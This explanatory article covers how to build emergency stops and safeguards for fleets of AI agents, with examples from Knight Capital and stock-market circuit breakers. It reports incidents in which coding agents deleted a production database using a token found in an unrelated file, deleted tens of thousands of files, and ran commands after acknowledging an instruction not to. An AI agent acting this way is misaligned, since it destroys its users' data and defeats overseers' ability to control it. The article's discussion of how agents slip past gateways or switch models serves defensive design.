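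Knight also had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running the abandoned function too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, and a rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would probably have prevented most of the loss.

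### Deletions that took seconds

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) gives the founder's account. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

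About 30 hours later, when Crane wrote his account, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, and the newest usable backup seemed to be three months old. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. By 27 April Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in, which is compatible with the long wait Crane describes.

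The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gave complete access, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that one request deleted the volume immediately and that the customer had no way to undo it, which matters most for stopping a fleet in time.

The second case rests on weaker evidence, a developer's post on Reddit that is no longer available. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went well. In the last, the agent was clearing out a test environment that contained 614 Windows folder links. It treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them to the originals and deleted 48,218 working files. It also destroyed the project's saved history, which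 was on the same computer. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged.

At an even pace, that is about 470 files a second. A person who stopped the agent after a minute would have lost about 28,000 files, and an automatic breaker that took two seconds would have lost about 940. At PocketOS, neither the breaker nor a limit of one action a minute would have prevented the damage, because there was only one harmful action.

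### When a stop is too slow

An operator can work out in advance how fast a stop must be. Suppose the shop can absorb $100,000 in mistaken refunds, which is 2,500 refunds at an average of $40 each. The fleet issues 1,800 refunds a minute, so if a flaw sends them all to the wrong customers, the shop has 83 seconds to detect the problem, decide to stop the fleet and halt it. People are unlikely to manage that. No stop is fast enough for an action the shop can't tolerate even once, such as deleting the customer database.

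The shop then needs some other protection in place before the action happens. It can withhold the permission, cap the number of such actions, require a person's approval, delay the effect or keep a backup. Approval works only if the agent can't approve its own actions. Crane suggests confirmation by text message or email, though this fails if the agent can read the inbox.

Delays give staff time to intervene without slowing the agent's work. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions requested by software would wait 48 hours, as deletions made on its website already did. Abdelwahab describes the mechanism as a scheduled job that calculates when the deletion should happen and then, by default, waits. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions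 through the software interface were immediate and permanent, so customers couldn't count on a rescue like the one PocketOS received.

The waiting period has to be longer than the longest time when nobody is looking. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday afternoon. Agents also must not have permission to skip the wait.

The shop can delay refunds in the same way. If it holds each refund for d minutes before paying and needs T minutes to halt the fleet, the refunds that escape are

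1,800 × (T − d), or none if T is less than d.

With a 15-minute hold on refunds, a halt after ten minutes means none go out, as long as staff can cancel those still waiting. A halt after 20 minutes lets 9,000 through instead of 36,000. Customers would hardly notice the hold, since bank refunds usually take days, but an email that answers an urgent question is harder to delay.

Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them too, and they don't reverse effects outside the database. When Crane first restored the three-month-old copy, newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Even with an hourly backup, the shop could lose its records of up to 360,000 actions, although customers would still have their refunds and emails.

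### Where to cut the agents off

A stop can act at the tools, the credentials or the model.

| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway that handles all tool calls | Every call, or only chosen kinds such as refunds | Requests already forwarded, and agents that reach a service directly |
| Credentials | Access to any service that checks them | Tokens that stay valid until they expire, and credentials the operator doesn't know about |
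| The model endpoint | Any further decisions by the agents | Commands already running, and harnesses that switch to another model |

The gateway is usually the best place to start, because it can block the next refund within seconds and leave harmless work running. But it has to be the only route to the tools. The agent at PocketOS sent its request straight to Railway, so the request would have bypassed a gateway in front of its approved tools.

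Revoking credentials closes such side routes, but staff can revoke only the credentials they know about, and the PocketOS agent had found its token in a file. Revocation can also be slow if services accept tokens until they expire. With the hour-long tokens in the earlier example, the fleet can take about 180,000 more actions after the shop stops renewing them, compared with about 15,000 with five-minute tokens.

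Closing the model endpoint stops the agents from choosing new steps, but it does not stop a clean-up script that one of them has already started. If the harness switches to a second provider when the first fails, it will also switch when the endpoint is closed, and the agents will carry on with a different model. The stop must therefore turn off this switching too.

None of these controls should need the agents' cooperation. Crane cites a case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat AI models like employees who could make mistakes or be compromised. His *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) calls for systems whose actions people "can always contain". He wants the controls kept separate from the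 model, citing a 1970s computer security rule that software should have no way to get around or change its own restrictions. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports seven rules for companies, including that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

That authority helps little if the stop depends on the service that is failing. If staff sign in to the stop page through the same login service as the agents, a flood of agent logins can lock them out. The shop needs a separate way for staff to reach that page, and each cell's gateway should be able to enforce the stop by itself.

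One way to do this is to have each gateway block actions unless it has received a "continue" signal in the last 30 seconds. The stop then takes effect within 30 seconds, or at most 3,000 actions, even if the network between staff and the cells has failed. But all 20 cells then depend on the same signal, and they all halt if its sender crashes. The shop could limit this disruption by applying the rule only to refunds, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse.

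### Half-finished work

A stop will interrupt up to 1,000 cases, one for each agent. About 30% of the fleet's actions are refunds, so around 300 agents may be in the middle of one. In some of these cases, the payment service will have paid the refund but the agent won't have recorded it yet. If the harness repeats each agent's last action after the restart, the shop could pay up to 300 refunds twice.

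To prevent this, the harness can record each refund with a unique number before requesting it. The payment service rejects any second request with the same number. After a halt, the harness checks the status of each unfinished refund with the payment service and passes unclear cases to staff. Agents should also reread the case before continuing, because the customer may have spoken to staff in the meantime.

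Staff have to remove the cause of the failure before restarting, including any false notes in the agents' memory. They can then start one repaired cell as a canary and check its work. A ten-minute halt leaves a backlog of up to 60,000 actions, which the fleet needs 100 minutes to clear with its 10% spare capacity. It makes sense to let anyone on call stop the fleet but require two people to restart it, since waiting for a second opinion does far less harm once the agents are idle.

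### Halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have experience stopping thousands of automated participants at once. Before 3:25 PM, all US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts had happened only once, in 1997, before four occurred in March 2020, according to the legal review *2020 hindsight* (2020).

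In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and several large trading firms examined the four halts.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 AM | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 AM | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 AM | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 PM | −5.2% |

Software checked the index every second, and the halt reached more than 9,000 securities. The decision took almost no time because the exchanges had agreed on the thresholds years before. Unlike the other exchanges, the futures exchange CME didn't receive the automatic message, so its staff halted trading by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in that time. Those trades stood, but options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. If halting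 one of the shop's cells also took a minute, its agents would take 300 more actions in that time.

Trading resumed through auctions, which gather waiting orders and match them at a single price. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group also found that prices were less volatile after reopening, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, summarised by DerivSource, found that selling pressure eased. Both groups represent exchanges, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without halts. The halts gave traders time but did not end the falls. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

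China's circuit breaker worked much worse. It took effect on 1 January 2016, and it paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the second threshold about seven minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January the index reached it about two minutes after the pause, and the market closed before 10 in the morning. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

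Critics said the breaker had sped up the selling because investors rushed to get out before it halted trading. The speed of the falls after each pause fits this explanation. China's securities regulator accepted that the breaker had this "magnet effect" to some degree, but said it was not the main cause of the crash. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai index also fell more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January, when no breaker was in force.

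There is little sign that traders rushed to sell before the US halts. On 18 March the index fell for about two hours before it was down 7%, and on the other three days futures prices had already hit their limit overnight. The first two US thresholds are also six percentage points apart, compared with two in China. China's breaker therefore probably sped up the last part of each fall without causing the fall itself.

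The shop's agents have no savings to rescue, so they are less likely to rush before a pause. Customers might, if the shop announces that refunds will stop at noon. China's pauses are more useful as a warning about automatic restarts. When the market reopened after 15 minutes, investors had the same worries and the rules were the same. A fleet that restarts on a timer will likewise face the same trigger with its flaw unfixed.

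### False alarms and essential work

A false alarm also has a price, and staff usually have to decide before they know whether the alarm is real. Suppose a real fault makes every action harmful, and a harmful action does h times as much damage as a missed one. If p is the chance that the alarm is real, stopping is better when

p × h > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + h).

If a harmful action is ten times as bad as a missed one, staff should stop the fleet when they think the alarm has more than a 9% chance of being real. For agents that pass urgent messages to doctors, a missed action might be ten times as bad as a harmful one, and the threshold rises to 91%.

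A complete stop is harder to justify when the fault is milder. If a fault spoils only one action in 20, stopping the fleet blocks 19 good actions for every bad one it prevents. Even when staff are certain of the fault, stopping is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. Blocking only refunds, as suggested earlier for a pooled breaker, would let 70% of the fleet's work continue.

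Operators of essential services need a replacement ready before they can safely stop a fleet of agents. This might be a simple program that forwards every urgent message to the nearest doctor, or a few staff who handle the most serious cases. Without one, people will be reluctant to stop the fleet and will take longer to decide.

### Practising the stop

The companies that run the US market's data feeds test the market-wide halt four times a year. Preparations for a 2019 test showed that the exchanges planned to reopen in different ways on the day after a 20% fall. They had agreed on a common procedure by March 2020. The working group then recommended that major trading firms take part in a test every year and confirm that they can process, or have tried to process, both the halt and the restart. A later SEC order describes rules that require an exchange to join every industry-wide test and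 help analyse any real halt.

The shop could stop one cell for two minutes every month, which delays about 600 actions, and stop the whole fleet once a year at a quiet hour. Staff should measure the time until the last action reaches a tool, because the control panel may show a halt before actions have stopped. They should also practise the restart and check for duplicate refunds.

Drills can also cause failures. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster test with made-up data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million.
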